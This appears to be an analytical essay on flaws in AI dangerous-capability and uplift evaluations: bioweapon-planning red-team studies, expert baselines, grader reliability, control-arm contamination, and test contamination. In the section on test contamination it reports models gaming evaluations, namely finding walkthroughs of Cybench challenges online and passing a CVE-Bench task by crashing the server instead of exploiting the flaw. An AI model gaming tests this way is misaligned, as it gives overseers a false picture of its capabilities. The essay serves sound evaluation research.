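Differences between participants dominated an early study by the research institute RAND, which Walsh judged inconclusive. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how 45 researchers in teams of three played non-state attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. The models dated from summer 2023 and are now several generations old, but the study's design is still instructive.

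The main comparison used twelve "red" teams. RAND suggested that each include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone familiar with language models. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. Four judges with biology expertise and four with security expertise rated the plans' feasibility from 1 to 9. RAND combined the biological and operational ratings by taking the square root of their product, so strength in one could not fully make up for weakness in the other. The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and those without averaged 3.52, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

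This design balanced the difficulty of the scenarios across the arms, but not the skill or attitude of the teams. In the fourth scenario, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise. It got the lowest biology score of the four internet-only teams, although the judges generally thought another scenario posed the hardest biological problem. Without the fourth scenario, the average difference between teams with and without a model would be −0.56 instead of −0.22. The models may have helped more in that scenario, as Mouton and colleagues acknowledge, but a single uncooperative team could also explain the change.

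RAND added three teams with different backgrounds to the third scenario, which gives a rare view of how much the people mattered.

| Team | Background | Access | Score out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Mixed | Internet only | 3.57 |
| Red | Mixed | Internet and LLM A | 2.37 |
| Red | Mixed | Internet and LLM B | 3.24 |
| Crimson | Operational experience, little biology or AI | Internet and LLM A | 2.12 |
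| Crimson | Operational experience, little biology or AI | Internet and LLM B | 1.25 |
| Black | Strong AI skills, little biology or operations | Internet and LLM B | 5.24 |

The black team scored four points higher than the crimson team with the same model and scenario, a gap 18 times the average difference between teams with and without a model. Part of that gap came from the scoring. The black team finished late, so only four judges rated its plan, and they did so without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, Mouton and colleagues reasonably concluded that team make-up seemed to matter more than access to a model.

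The chat logs and interviews suggest that the black team succeeded because it read published research carefully, not because it was skilled with AI. The team did not rely on the model for the central parts of its plan. The crimson teams' poor performance does not show that the models gave inexperienced people no help, because RAND had no crimson team with only the internet for comparison. Many threat models concern inexperienced attackers like these.

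RAND's main finding was that planning a biological attack was beyond the models' abilities. Comparing twelve teams that differed this much could not establish that, and Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected only a difference of about one full point or more. The low scores in every arm are better evidence, since no plan reached the "satisfactory" range. But the low scores could also mean that the participants were poor stand-ins for real attackers, a possibility the report raises.

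Mouton and colleagues propose that later studies use more teams, standardise their skills and give everyone some background information or a starting idea for the plan. Shared information would make the teams more alike, but it could also hide uplift by giving the control teams facts they would otherwise have needed a model to find.

### Which experts a model beats

A claim that a model "beats experts" depends just as much on who the experts were and how they took the test. Such claims now often cite SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Of these questions, 221 include an image. Virologists wrote the questions from their own experience, other experts reviewed them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. For the human baseline, virologists answered questions matched to their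 declared specialties.

The virologists averaged 22.1% on these selections, which were matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test. A fairer comparison uses the same selections for both, and on those o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists. The matching favoured the humans, who would probably have done worse on virology in general, making the model look even stronger.

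In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review by the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) think this result gives special weight to concerns about bioweapons, because the questions are hard and test practical knowledge. But they are still sceptical of inferring uplift from scores on question sets. In their view, poor scores are good evidence that a model adds little risk, but high scores are ambiguous.

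The results need caution because each correct answer is the consensus of a few virologists, so 22.1% measures how often one virologist working alone agrees with a small group of colleagues. SecureBio suspects that models do well because their training data contain the combined opinions of many experts. A model that beats most individual virologists may therefore be no better than a laboratory whose members consult each other, which the virologist who wrote the account describes as normal practice. SecureBio also found a few questions on which AI systems consistently disagreed with the answer key. If the systems are right, the test understates their ability, but experts of the same standard as those who wrote the key may be unable to determine whether they are.

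The questions also contain expertise. A virologist has decided which details of the failed experiment matter and has often supplied a useful photograph. A novice might leave out the important detail or fail to notice that anything had gone wrong. SecureBio accepts part of this objection but replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can help a novice get far enough to need expert advice. Evaluators could test that reply by having novices describe the failed experiments in their own words and comparing the model's scores on the novices' and virologists' versions.

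The time, tools and pay given to human participants can also change whether a model appears to outperform them. Suppose specialists would score 60% with an hour per question but only 40% with ten minutes. A model that scores 50% would outperform them only under the ten-minute limit. People who receive a flat fee may stop once an answer looks plausible, whereas a bonus for each correct answer gives them a reason to check it. A baseline of experts who work without AI will become less relevant as more experts use it.

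*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of language-understanding tests, found that many comparisons with humans favoured the systems or were otherwise unfair. It concluded that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman or that humans were still better. A weak human baseline makes a model look impressive, which helps a developer that wants to advertise it. In a safety evaluation, the incentive can reverse. If a threshold depends on matching experts, a developer can keep its model below the threshold by choosing exceptional experts and giving them plenty of time.

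*STREAM (ChemBio)* makes these choices easier to spot by recommending that developers report how many people took the test, their fields and qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them and got them to perform well, and any differences between their test and the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that the reports gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and omitted a few altogether.

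The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that its virology result covers only the text questions and excludes the 172 that require images. It also states that the human score on a related pathogen test comes from questions matched to each expert, not from the whole test. Readers need these details to tell whether the people and the model answered the same questions.

### Graders who know less than the work demands

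A program can check a multiple-choice answer, but a person has to judge whether a written protocol would work. A grader without the necessary expertise may accept a well-written protocol with a mistake that would make it fail, or reject a sound method because it isn't in the marking scheme. *STREAM (ChemBio)* mentions a simpler version of the second error, in which a marking scheme excludes correct answers given in different units.

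Grading errors that are equally common in both arms make a real effect look smaller. Suppose graders wrongly pass 20% of unworkable plans and wrongly fail 20% of workable ones. A true gap of 20 percentage points between the arms shrinks to 12, and detecting it takes almost three times as many participants.

Grading errors that depend on writing style are more dangerous, because they can create apparent uplift where there is none. Suppose 20% of the plans in each arm would work, and graders pass all of these. They also pass 10% of the unworkable plans that are plainly written and 30% of those that are polished. If the control arm's plans are plainly written, and AI polishes the other arm's writing without improving the science, graders will pass 28% of the control arm's plans and 44% of the AI arm's.

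Blinding graders to the source of each answer prevents them from marking AI-assisted work more generously because they expect it to be better. It can't prevent the error in this example, which comes from the text itself. Blinding can also fail if graders recognise a model's style, so evaluators should ask them to guess which arm produced each answer and report how often they were right. If style reveals the source, an editor can put all the answers into a common format, though that takes time and may alter the content. Evaluators can also include plausible protocols with known faults to measure how often graders miss the faults.

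Participants are harder to blind than graders, because they know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues point out that people's expectations of AI can affect their performance, and that blinding the graders solves only part of this problem.

Each score in RAND's study depended on many judgments. The judges rated the plans separately, then met for two days. For each plan, the judge who had given the lowest score explained it first, then the judge who had given the highest, and then all the judges gave final scores. Four of the eight judges worked for RAND or Gryphon Scientific, the two organisations that had supplied all 45 participants. Mouton and colleagues describe the scoring process in detail but do not say whether the judges knew which teams had used a model. Even if the judges were not told, one who recognised a colleague's ideas could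 have known whether that team had used a model.

The judges mostly agreed before they met, which is reassuring about consistency but not about accuracy. Graders with the same gap in their knowledge will make the same mistake. High agreement can also be misleading when most answers fail. Suppose two graders read 100 plans and each finds ten workable. They agree that 82 are unworkable and two are workable, and disagree about the other 16. Their agreement rate is 84%, but two people who passed 10% of plans at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

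κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Here the graders hardly agree about which plans would work, and those are the plans that matter most. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for an agreement statistic such as kappa, along with the graders' qualifications, how many marked each answer and how they settled disagreements. It warns that a majority vote can suppress a legitimate dissenting view. The lone dissenter may be the only grader with enough laboratory experience to see that an unusual plan would succeed, so evaluators should report such cases separately instead of just averaging the scores.

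Ho and Berg found that outsiders often cannot check any of this. Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire bioweapons. It published the internet group's average score of 25% but not the marking scheme. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed scheme could teach readers what a workable plan needs. Ho and Berg argue that this risk does not explain why developers also leave out harmless facts, such as the range of possible scores.

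Expert graders are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use AI models to grade answers. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, AI graders can recognise answers from their own model family and score them too highly. In an uplift trial, a grader from the same family as the system being tested could therefore favour the treatment arm. Using a grader from another developer reduces that risk, and averaging several gradings of each answer reduces random variation.

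*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report whether they checked the AI grader against human experts or another AI grader, and how closely the two agreed. A developer that made no such check can still meet the standard by explaining why. The standard's sample wording describes a rank correlation of about 0.8 between an AI grader and human experts, which shows only that they ranked the answers similarly. A grader that scored every answer two points higher than the experts did would have a perfect rank correlation with them and could still push a model over a fixed threshold. Evaluators should also compare average scores, separately for each arm. Neither comparison will detect mistakes that both the human experts and the AI grader overlook.

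### Whom the participants stand for

Even with balanced arms and skilled graders, the participants may not resemble the people who might cause harm. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they use students, professionals or subject experts as proxies. Paskov and colleagues note that these people differ from real attackers in their motives, incentives and constraints. Cost also limits the choice. One researcher they interviewed used law students in a study of AI in legal work because practising lawyers were too expensive.

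A proxy can bias the result in either direction. Students may know more biology than many potential attackers, which could make AI look less necessary or, if they know what to ask, more useful. Ho and Berg point out that a trial in a real laboratory may understate the risk because actual attackers could work for longer and with more determination. It may also overstate the risk because the researchers provide equipment that an attacker would have to obtain. Adding more students would make the estimate for students more precise but would not resolve these uncertainties.

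Participants also reflect how skilled users are with AI at a single moment. A researcher at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might get little from a model today but succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Another complained that people confuse how much a model helps current users with how much it would help over the next few years as users become more skilled. Most trials measure the first, but a release decision depends on both. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can keep improving their technique with it indefinitely.

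Evaluators can better estimate the risk over a model's lifetime by reporting results for practised users separately, because many of today's novices will become practised users. In the earlier example, AI raised the success rate by 10 percentage points on average, but by 30 among practised users. The effect on practised users is harder to estimate, because a median-sized trial of 110 people would have only 11 of them in each arm if they made up a fifth of participants. To get a useful estimate, evaluators will have to recruit practised users deliberately or train novices for weeks before the trial.

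## Contaminated comparison groups in uplift trials

Practised AI users may also be the hardest people to keep in a control arm, because they are used to asking a chatbot whenever they get stuck. Suppose the escape-room owner makes half her players leave their phones in a locker, and a quarter of those players smuggle in a second phone. Their results count towards the control arm even though they had the same help as the players who kept their phones. This is called control contamination, and it makes a useful system look less useful than it is. Players who have the system but never open it have the same effect.

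Take a system that raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, a true effect of 20 percentage points. If 25% of the control arm use it anyway, that arm's success rate rises to 25%. If 10% of the treatment arm don't use it, their arm's rate falls to 38%. The trial then finds a gap of 13 points. In general:

observed effect = true effect × (share of treatment arm using AI − share of control arm using AI)

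In this example, the formula gives 20 × (0.90 − 0.25) = 13. It assumes that AI helps everyone equally and that the AI the controls use is as good as the one being tested. A control participant who asks a weaker chatbot one question will dilute the result less than the formula implies.

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it rises by a factor of about 1 ÷ 0.65², or 2.4. A trial with 79 people per arm would have 80% power without contamination but has about 43% with it. Recruiting more people restores the power, but the estimate is still too low. With 1,000 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9 to 17 points, which excludes the true effect of 20. A developer that had promised to add safeguards unless the upper end fell below 18 points would not have to add them.

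### How the arms become alike

One researcher told Paskov and colleagues to expect much more cheating in AI trials than in drug trials, where people who don't get the drug usually have no other way to obtain it. Practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* describe control participants who could turn to commercial AI tools "after hours". Longer trials give them more opportunities to do this. Bonuses for success make participants try as hard as a determined attacker might, but they also reward cheating.

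Control participants can also use AI without meaning to, since search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. Some evaluators define the control condition as the online resources of 2023, but these are hard to recreate. Even with chatbots blocked, participants can still read web pages that people have since written with AI.

In a spillover, the benefit of the AI system reaches the control arm indirectly. For example, someone in the treatment arm might get a working method from the system and describe it over lunch to a control participant, who uses it the next day. If such conversations pass on a quarter of the benefit, a true effect of 20 points is measured as 15, even though no control participant has used a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees worry most about classrooms, laboratories and workplaces, where people swap advice. Shared equipment may also push the result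 in either direction, because a participant who contaminates a laboratory hood can ruin other people's samples in either arm.

Practitioners often see people in the treatment arm use AI less than the researchers expected. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person over the eight weeks. Light use belongs in an estimate of what ordinary novices would gain from access, but it biases an estimate of what a persistent attacker could gain.

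The AI system may also change during a trial. Providers sometimes update models and safety filters without announcing it. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues found that a model had begun to refuse more requests after his team had designed its experiment, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues identified nine problems from their interviews and judge this to be the only one with little or no precedent in older kinds of trial.

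If an update reaches the whole treatment arm at once, the comparison between the arms is still fair, but the result mixes the effects of the old and new versions. A system that adds 20 points for the first half of the trial and 5 points after the provider tightens a filter might show an average gain of 12.5, which is not the effect of either version. If participants start on different dates, or the provider updates some accounts first, people in the same arm receive different treatments. The measured uplift falls if the update tightens filters and rises if it improves the model.

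The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur, but they don't show how common contamination is. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, although such companies run many of the trials that inform release decisions.

### Analysing by assignment or by use

An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the arm they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. In the example, it gives an effect of 13 points. This is a sound estimate of the effect of being offered the system in that trial, because random assignment still makes the two groups comparable. Safety decisions usually depend on the effect of using the system, which is 20 points here.

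Dropping everyone who broke the rules can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose everyone in the treatment arm uses AI and 40% succeed. In the control arm, a quarter cheat by using AI. They are the keenest participants and would have succeeded 40% of the time without it, while the rest succeed 13% of the time. Removing the cheats gives an estimated effect of 27 points instead of the true 20, because the equally keen people in the treatment arm are still counted. If the cheats are instead the participants who are struggling, removing them makes the effect look too small.

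A better method divides the intention-to-treat result by the difference in AI use between the arms: 13 ÷ 0.65 = 20. This estimates the average effect on compliers, the people who use AI if assigned to it and don't otherwise. It assumes that assignment affects success only through the use of AI and that nobody deliberately does the opposite of what they were told.

The correction does not make a small trial more informative. With 79 people per arm, the intention-to-treat interval runs from about −1 to 27 points, and dividing both ends by 0.65 gives about −2 to 42 points. The relevant upper limit for ruling out an effect of a given size from using the system is 42 points.

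The correction also depends on an accurate record of who used AI. If 25% of the control arm used it but only 10% admit it, researchers will divide by 0.80 and get 16 points. The method can't correct for spillovers at all, because control participants benefit without using AI themselves and the usage records don't capture that benefit. Evaluators should publish the intention-to-treat result, the complier estimate and the rates of use behind it, so that readers can redo the calculation under more cautious assumptions.

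### Keeping the arms apart

Preventing contamination is better than correcting for it, and Paskov and colleagues collected several ways to prevent it. Researchers can hand out restricted laptops and block AI sites on the network. These measures work well in a supervised room, but they can't stop anyone from using a personal phone at home. Usage logs miss that phone use too. Some interviewees suggest removing participants whose logs show prohibited AI use, but this brings back the problem of unequal groups unless the researchers also report the result with everyone included.

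An amnesty after the trial, which lets participants admit to using AI without losing pay, can reveal use that the logs miss. Some people will still keep quiet, so the number who admit it is a minimum for the number who used AI. Hong and colleagues used restricted laptops, blocked AI sites and search summaries, and kept the two arms in separate rooms, and 4 of their 76 control participants reported occasional AI use. Even if three times as many had used it throughout, contamination would have hidden only about 16% of the effect.

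Separate rooms, staggered schedules and recruitment from different places all reduce spillovers. They can also create differences between the arms, for example if one group always works in the morning. Researchers can avoid this by running both arms in every time slot, which takes more space and staff.

A provider can keep the system from changing by guaranteeing access to a frozen version for the length of the trial. Researchers need the developer's cooperation for this unless the model's weights are public and they can run their own copy. A frozen version may also be out of date by the time the results appear. If freezing is impossible, researchers can at least record the version and the refusals in every session so that they can tell when something changed.

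All these controls are easier to apply in a short trial in a closed room, but such a trial is weaker evidence of what people can learn to do with AI over months. Paskov and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between realism and control.

### People who will not work without AI

Blocking websites does not help when people refuse to join the trial. METR had this problem when it measured how much AI speeds up software developers, which is relevant to whether AI could accelerate AI research.

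*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers working on projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. Allowing AI made the tasks take 19% longer. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Asking people how much AI helps them is therefore a poor substitute for a control condition.

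Contamination doesn't explain the slowdown. Screen recordings showed that developers used no AI in 16.4% of the recorded tasks that allowed it, and the researchers found forbidden AI use in 3 of 54 recordings. Both shrink the measured effect, whether it is a speedup or a slowdown, so correcting for these rates would turn a 19% slowdown into one of about 24%. After the trial, however, one developer said he probably wouldn't take part in another, because he didn't want to do half his work without AI.

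Many more developers felt that way by the time of the follow-up, which METR (2026) began in August 2025. The follow-up had 57 participants, including ten from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

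METR thinks these figures probably understate the true speedup. Some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Another submitted tasks but completed none of the ones where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

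Suppose AI cuts the time a developer needs by 10% on six tasks and by 60% on four others of the same length. The average saving is 30%. If she withholds the four tasks on which AI helps most, a trial will measure a saving of only 10%, even with perfect randomisation and no cheating.

The size of the bias in METR's data is uncertain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a pseudonymous analysis (TFD, 2026), estimated a 6% speedup across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If a third of all tasks were missing and AI would have sped those up by 12%, the overall figure would rise only to 8%. But AI may well have sped up the missing tasks more than any that developers were willing to submit, and no reanalysis can recover the missing data. METR's belief that developers have become faster also rests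 partly on conversations with developers, and the first trial showed that their impressions can be very wrong.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable", partly because developers run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on one task hard to define. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone fixed tasks so that nobody can withhold the ones AI does best. Assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or none would also reduce selective submission of tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to take part, and the trial would have less statistical power.

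Researchers can also use the past as the control. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though he notes that others at METR disagree. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more code for each hour of expected work when they could use AI, although they took longer to finish. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is a reason to distrust lines of code as a measure. A historical comparison doesn't require finding people who will work without AI, but it can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed at the company.

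### Which comparison to use

Even when the control arm is uncontaminated, researchers must choose which tools it can use. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before AI coding assistants arrived, so the measured benefit of an assistant always depends on the tools it replaces. In a trial of a new model, the control arm could have no AI, last year's AI or the best model whose weights are public.

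Comparing a new model with no AI shows how far AI as a whole has changed what people can do, but this comparison is increasingly artificial, as METR's recruitment trouble shows. Last year's AI is closer to what people would otherwise use, so it gives a better estimate of what one new release adds. The argument for comparing with the best open model is that an attacker can download that model whatever the developer decides, so withholding the new one prevents only the harm it would add beyond the open model. But anyone who argues this way is treating the danger from existing models as acceptable. If developers use each other's latest models as the comparison, they can all keep reporting small effects while every model becomes more dangerous.

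In the invented figures below, 5% of novices complete a dangerous task without AI. The best open model is as good as the developer's model from two years earlier, and no open model helps before year 3.

| Year | Success with new model | Compared with no AI | Compared with last year's model | Compared with best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1.6 times | No earlier model | 1.6 times |
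| 2 | 12% | 2.4 times | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 3 | 18% | 3.6 times | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 4 | 27% | 5.4 times | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |

If the threshold is a tripling of the success rate, the model crosses it in year 3 when compared with no AI, but never crosses it in the other two columns. Yet by year 4, 22 more novices in every hundred can complete the task. An interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. A moving baseline also makes a change harder to detect. In year 4, a trial would need about 40 people per arm for 80% power if the control arm had no AI, but about 334 if it used last year's model.

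Paskov and colleagues' interviewees want evaluators to state what they are comparing a model against and to choose a comparison that suits the decision. For a release decision, the strongest design would have three arms: no AI, the best model already available, and the new model. It would measure both the total uplift and how much of it the new model adds, but it would need at least 50% more participants. Reusing an old control arm would require fewer new participants, but they may have more experience with AI than the people in the old trial, so the groups would differ in more than the model.

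A developer can also set part of its threshold as an absolute success rate, such as 15% of novices completing the task with the new model. Cheating in the control arm doesn't affect that rate, and the limit stays the same when a better open model is released. The rate still depends on choosing realistic participants and tasks, and on the treatment arm making full use of the system. It also doesn't measure how much of the success is due to AI, so it works best alongside a comparison.

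## Answers the model has already seen or can find during the test

An absolute success rate, like any other score, is useful only if the successes are genuine. Suppose three players get out of the escape-room owner's practice room. One had read the solutions in a blog post, another found the owner's solution sheet in a drawer, and the third stopped the clock by opening the fire exit. The owner records three escapes, but she has learned almost nothing about how these players would do in her hardest room.

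An AI system's training data may include the test items or close copies of them. The system may also find the answers during the test, either online or in files that the evaluators forgot to remove. It may gain access to the scoring details, or exploit a weakness in the scoring, and pass without doing the task. These are all forms of test contamination, but they change the meaning of a score in different ways.

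### What a contaminated score measures

A model that has trained on the test items may recall answers instead of working them out. Its score then measures how well it does on those items, not on the subject they represent. Recall can still be dangerous, because a model that has memorised how to fix a common fault in a laboratory procedure can help an attacker who runs into that fault. The same model may be unable to help with a slightly different fault, and the score does not show whether it can. Exposure to test material also comes in degrees. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, separates exact copies from paraphrases, solution templates, descriptions of the test and repeated public discussion, which may affect scores differently.

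In some cybersecurity evaluations, models have found the answers online during the test. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports a search of the records of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. One of CAISI's tests, Cybench, consists of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, and competitors often post walkthroughs online. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding its solution on the web, and one in which o3 did. With 40 tasks, each false success in a run adds 2.5 percentage points to the score. A score that includes such successes partly measures skill at searching, and although real attackers can also search the web, they would not find a walkthrough for the company they are attacking.

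CAISI also found models that exploited the scoring. In CVE-Bench, an agent must use a specified software flaw to cause a particular effect on a server. On a task that required making the server unresponsive, GPT-4o overloaded it with random data instead of using the flaw, and the scoring program recorded a success. That pass is no evidence that the model can exploit the flaw. It may be evidence of a skill other than the one being tested, because a model that breaks into its own scoring system has shown some hacking ability.

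The effect of contamination on an average score depends on more than the number of exposed items:

inflation = share of items exposed × (success rate when exposed − success rate on the same items without exposure)

If a model has seen 10% of a test's items and gets 95% of those right, a true score of 85% rises by only 1 percentage point, while a true score of 15% rises by 8 points, to 23%. Such contamination therefore distorts scores most on hard tests, which evaluators rely on to judge whether a model is near a dangerous threshold. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found contamination rates from 1% to 47% across six question sets. Contamination raised accuracy noticeably on some sets but hardly at all on another, which the same arithmetic helps explain.

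### How an inflated score can hide danger

Inflated scores usually cause false alarms. If a model fails a test even with some of the answers in its training data, the failure is, if anything, stronger evidence that it lacks the capability. But contamination can also, less obviously, leave a developer unable to validly rule out a capability.

When a model scores above a threshold, the developer may find signs of memorisation and dismiss the result. Dismissing this evidence of danger doesn't show that the model is safe, so the developer still has to find out how the model does on items it has never seen.

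Contamination can also hide progress. Suppose an older model would solve 40% of fresh items but scores 60% because it has seen a third of the test. The developer of the next model filters the test out of its training data, and that model scores 60% without having seen any of the items. A developer that relies on comparing the two scores would conclude that capability had not changed.

### Searching the training data

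The most direct check is to look for the test in the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large text collections, follows the standard procedure. It takes 50-character stretches of a question, moving forward one word at a time, and calculates:

η = number of stretches that appear in the training text ÷ number of stretches in the question

It classifies a question as clean if η is below 20%, suspicious if η is at least 20% but below 80%, and dirty if η is 80% or more. For example, if 12 of a question's 40 stretches appear in the training text, η is 30% and the question is suspicious.

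A paraphrase or translation leaves few 50-character stretches intact, so a question can pass as clean even though the model was trained on its content. A strong language model can search for the same meaning in different words, but *EvalSafetyGap* points out that this is expensive and depends on how good that model is. Outsiders usually cannot search a developer's training data, so they have to search the public web instead and will miss anything the developer bought or commissioned.

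*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used the web to check 513 questions from MMLU, a popular exam-style test. It flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five search results and the correct answer appeared there too. This flagged 13.8% of the questions, which is a useful rough minimum for how many are easy to find. The paper also estimates that contamination adds about 5.4 percentage points to scores in science and engineering subjects, but this figure is little more than an assumption, because it comes from multiplying accuracy by the flagged share and then by a fixed factor of 0.4. MMLU is also the test on which the 2023 report found little effect from exposure.

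Test authors can make the search easier by planting a marker string, often called a canary, in every test file. Developers can then exclude any document that contains the marker, and evaluators can check whether a model reproduces it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, has a 28-character marker. Its maintainers first look for an exact copy in a model's output, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. They then compare the marker with every stretch of output of the same length, using:

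similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other ÷ length of the longer string)

One wrong character gives a similarity of 0.96, so this step can catch a marker that the model remembers imperfectly.

Finding the marker is good evidence of exposure. Failing to find it proves little, because people who copy a question into a forum are unlikely to copy the marker, and a model can learn from a file without memorising a meaningless string. Many tests also have no marker. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination from a model's internal activity, lists four widely used ones, including MMLU.

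### Comparing old items with new ones

Evaluators who cannot search the training data can write new items and compare the scores. If a model gets 80% on the published items and 60% on new ones of equal difficulty, exposure is the likely explanation. Equal difficulty is hard to achieve. *Excess Separability* recommends that test authors reserve a random selection of items when they create a test, so that the published and reserved sets differ only by chance. It cites GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems written to match an older public set, as an example of how useful a matched set can be and how much work it takes to produce one later.

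This comparison needs more items than most dangerous-capability tests have. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% with 80% power takes about 1,090 items of each kind, by the sample-size formula for two success rates. Cybench has 40 items, and with 40 of each kind the fall would have to be about 30 percentage points to be detected with the same power. Rewritten items can also fail to show that a model has seen the originals. If an author changes the names and numbers but keeps the method, a model that has memorised the method will do equally well on both versions.

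A comparison that takes less work uses the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) builds questions from knowledge that changed before or after the cutoff and groups them into short periods, two months long for the older models it tested. A sharp drop in scores after the cutoff suggests that the model did better on earlier questions because it had seen the answers in training. Scores may not drop, even with contamination, if the later questions recycle old material or are easier, or if the developer added newer data in a later stage of training. Harder questions after the cutoff would lower scores even without contamination.

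Evaluators can still identify suspect scores by checking whether a test was published before the model's training data cutoff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 99.79% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and adds that contamination may have inflated it. The competition took place in February 2025, and the model's training data included public web data up to May. Anthropic tries to remove test items from the training data but says that this decontamination is "not an exact science".

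### Asking the model to recite the test

Another method is to show the model the start of a test item and see whether it can complete the rest word for word. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) estimated how often models pass this check on mathematics problems they have not seen before. When shown 80% of an unseen problem, models completed it exactly in 8.6% of cases, because so few words were left to guess. The paper recommends showing at most 60% of a problem and leaving at least 15 words. The estimate comes from only 60 unseen problems, so the false-positive rate for any one model is uncertain.

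If the model has seen few of the test items, even a modest false positive rate can make most of the recall check's flags wrong. For example, a model may have seen 100 of a test's 1,000 items. If the check catches 30 of those and wrongly flags 8.6% of the other 900, it will produce about 107 flags, of which only 28% are correct.

False negatives are a bigger problem for safety claims. They can occur when a model can no longer recite a problem but can still solve it. *How Much Is Left Matters* found almost no recall in models fine-tuned from heavily flagged ones, although they had inherited whatever the earlier models learned. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that further reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, makes earlier contamination harder to detect.

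Some checks look for subtler traces, such as whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the words of a test item. Researchers measure these detectors by how often they rank a randomly chosen seen item above an unseen one, so guessing scores 50%. According to *Excess Separability*, probability checks perform near chance when the seen and unseen items are otherwise alike. A published detector based on the model's internal activity scored 54% for items that appeared once in training and 52% for those that appeared twice. Detectors can do much better when the seen items are old and the unseen ones are new, but only because they pick up differences in topic and wording rather than traces of training.

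### The SWE-bench Verified audit

In February 2026 OpenAI tested models' recall of SWE-bench Verified and reviewed the benchmark itself. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of each problem and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says that tracking progress in this kind of work is an important part of the company's safety framework. Anthropic has used a hard subset of the same problems in its autonomy evaluations.

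OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. A further 5.1% had other faults.

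If the other 418 problems are all fair, a model that knows nothing beyond what it receives can expect to score at most:

83.6% + 16.4% × chance of guessing the hidden requirement

If a model has a 5% chance of guessing each faulty problem correctly, the limit is 84.4%. A model that scored 90% would have solved 450 problems, including at least 32 of the 82 faulty ones, whereas guessing would have solved about four. It must have had some other source of information, unless the reviewers overestimated how hard the faulty problems were. The source could be training exposure, a file in the test environment or a weakness in the tests, so evaluators would also need to check the transcripts.

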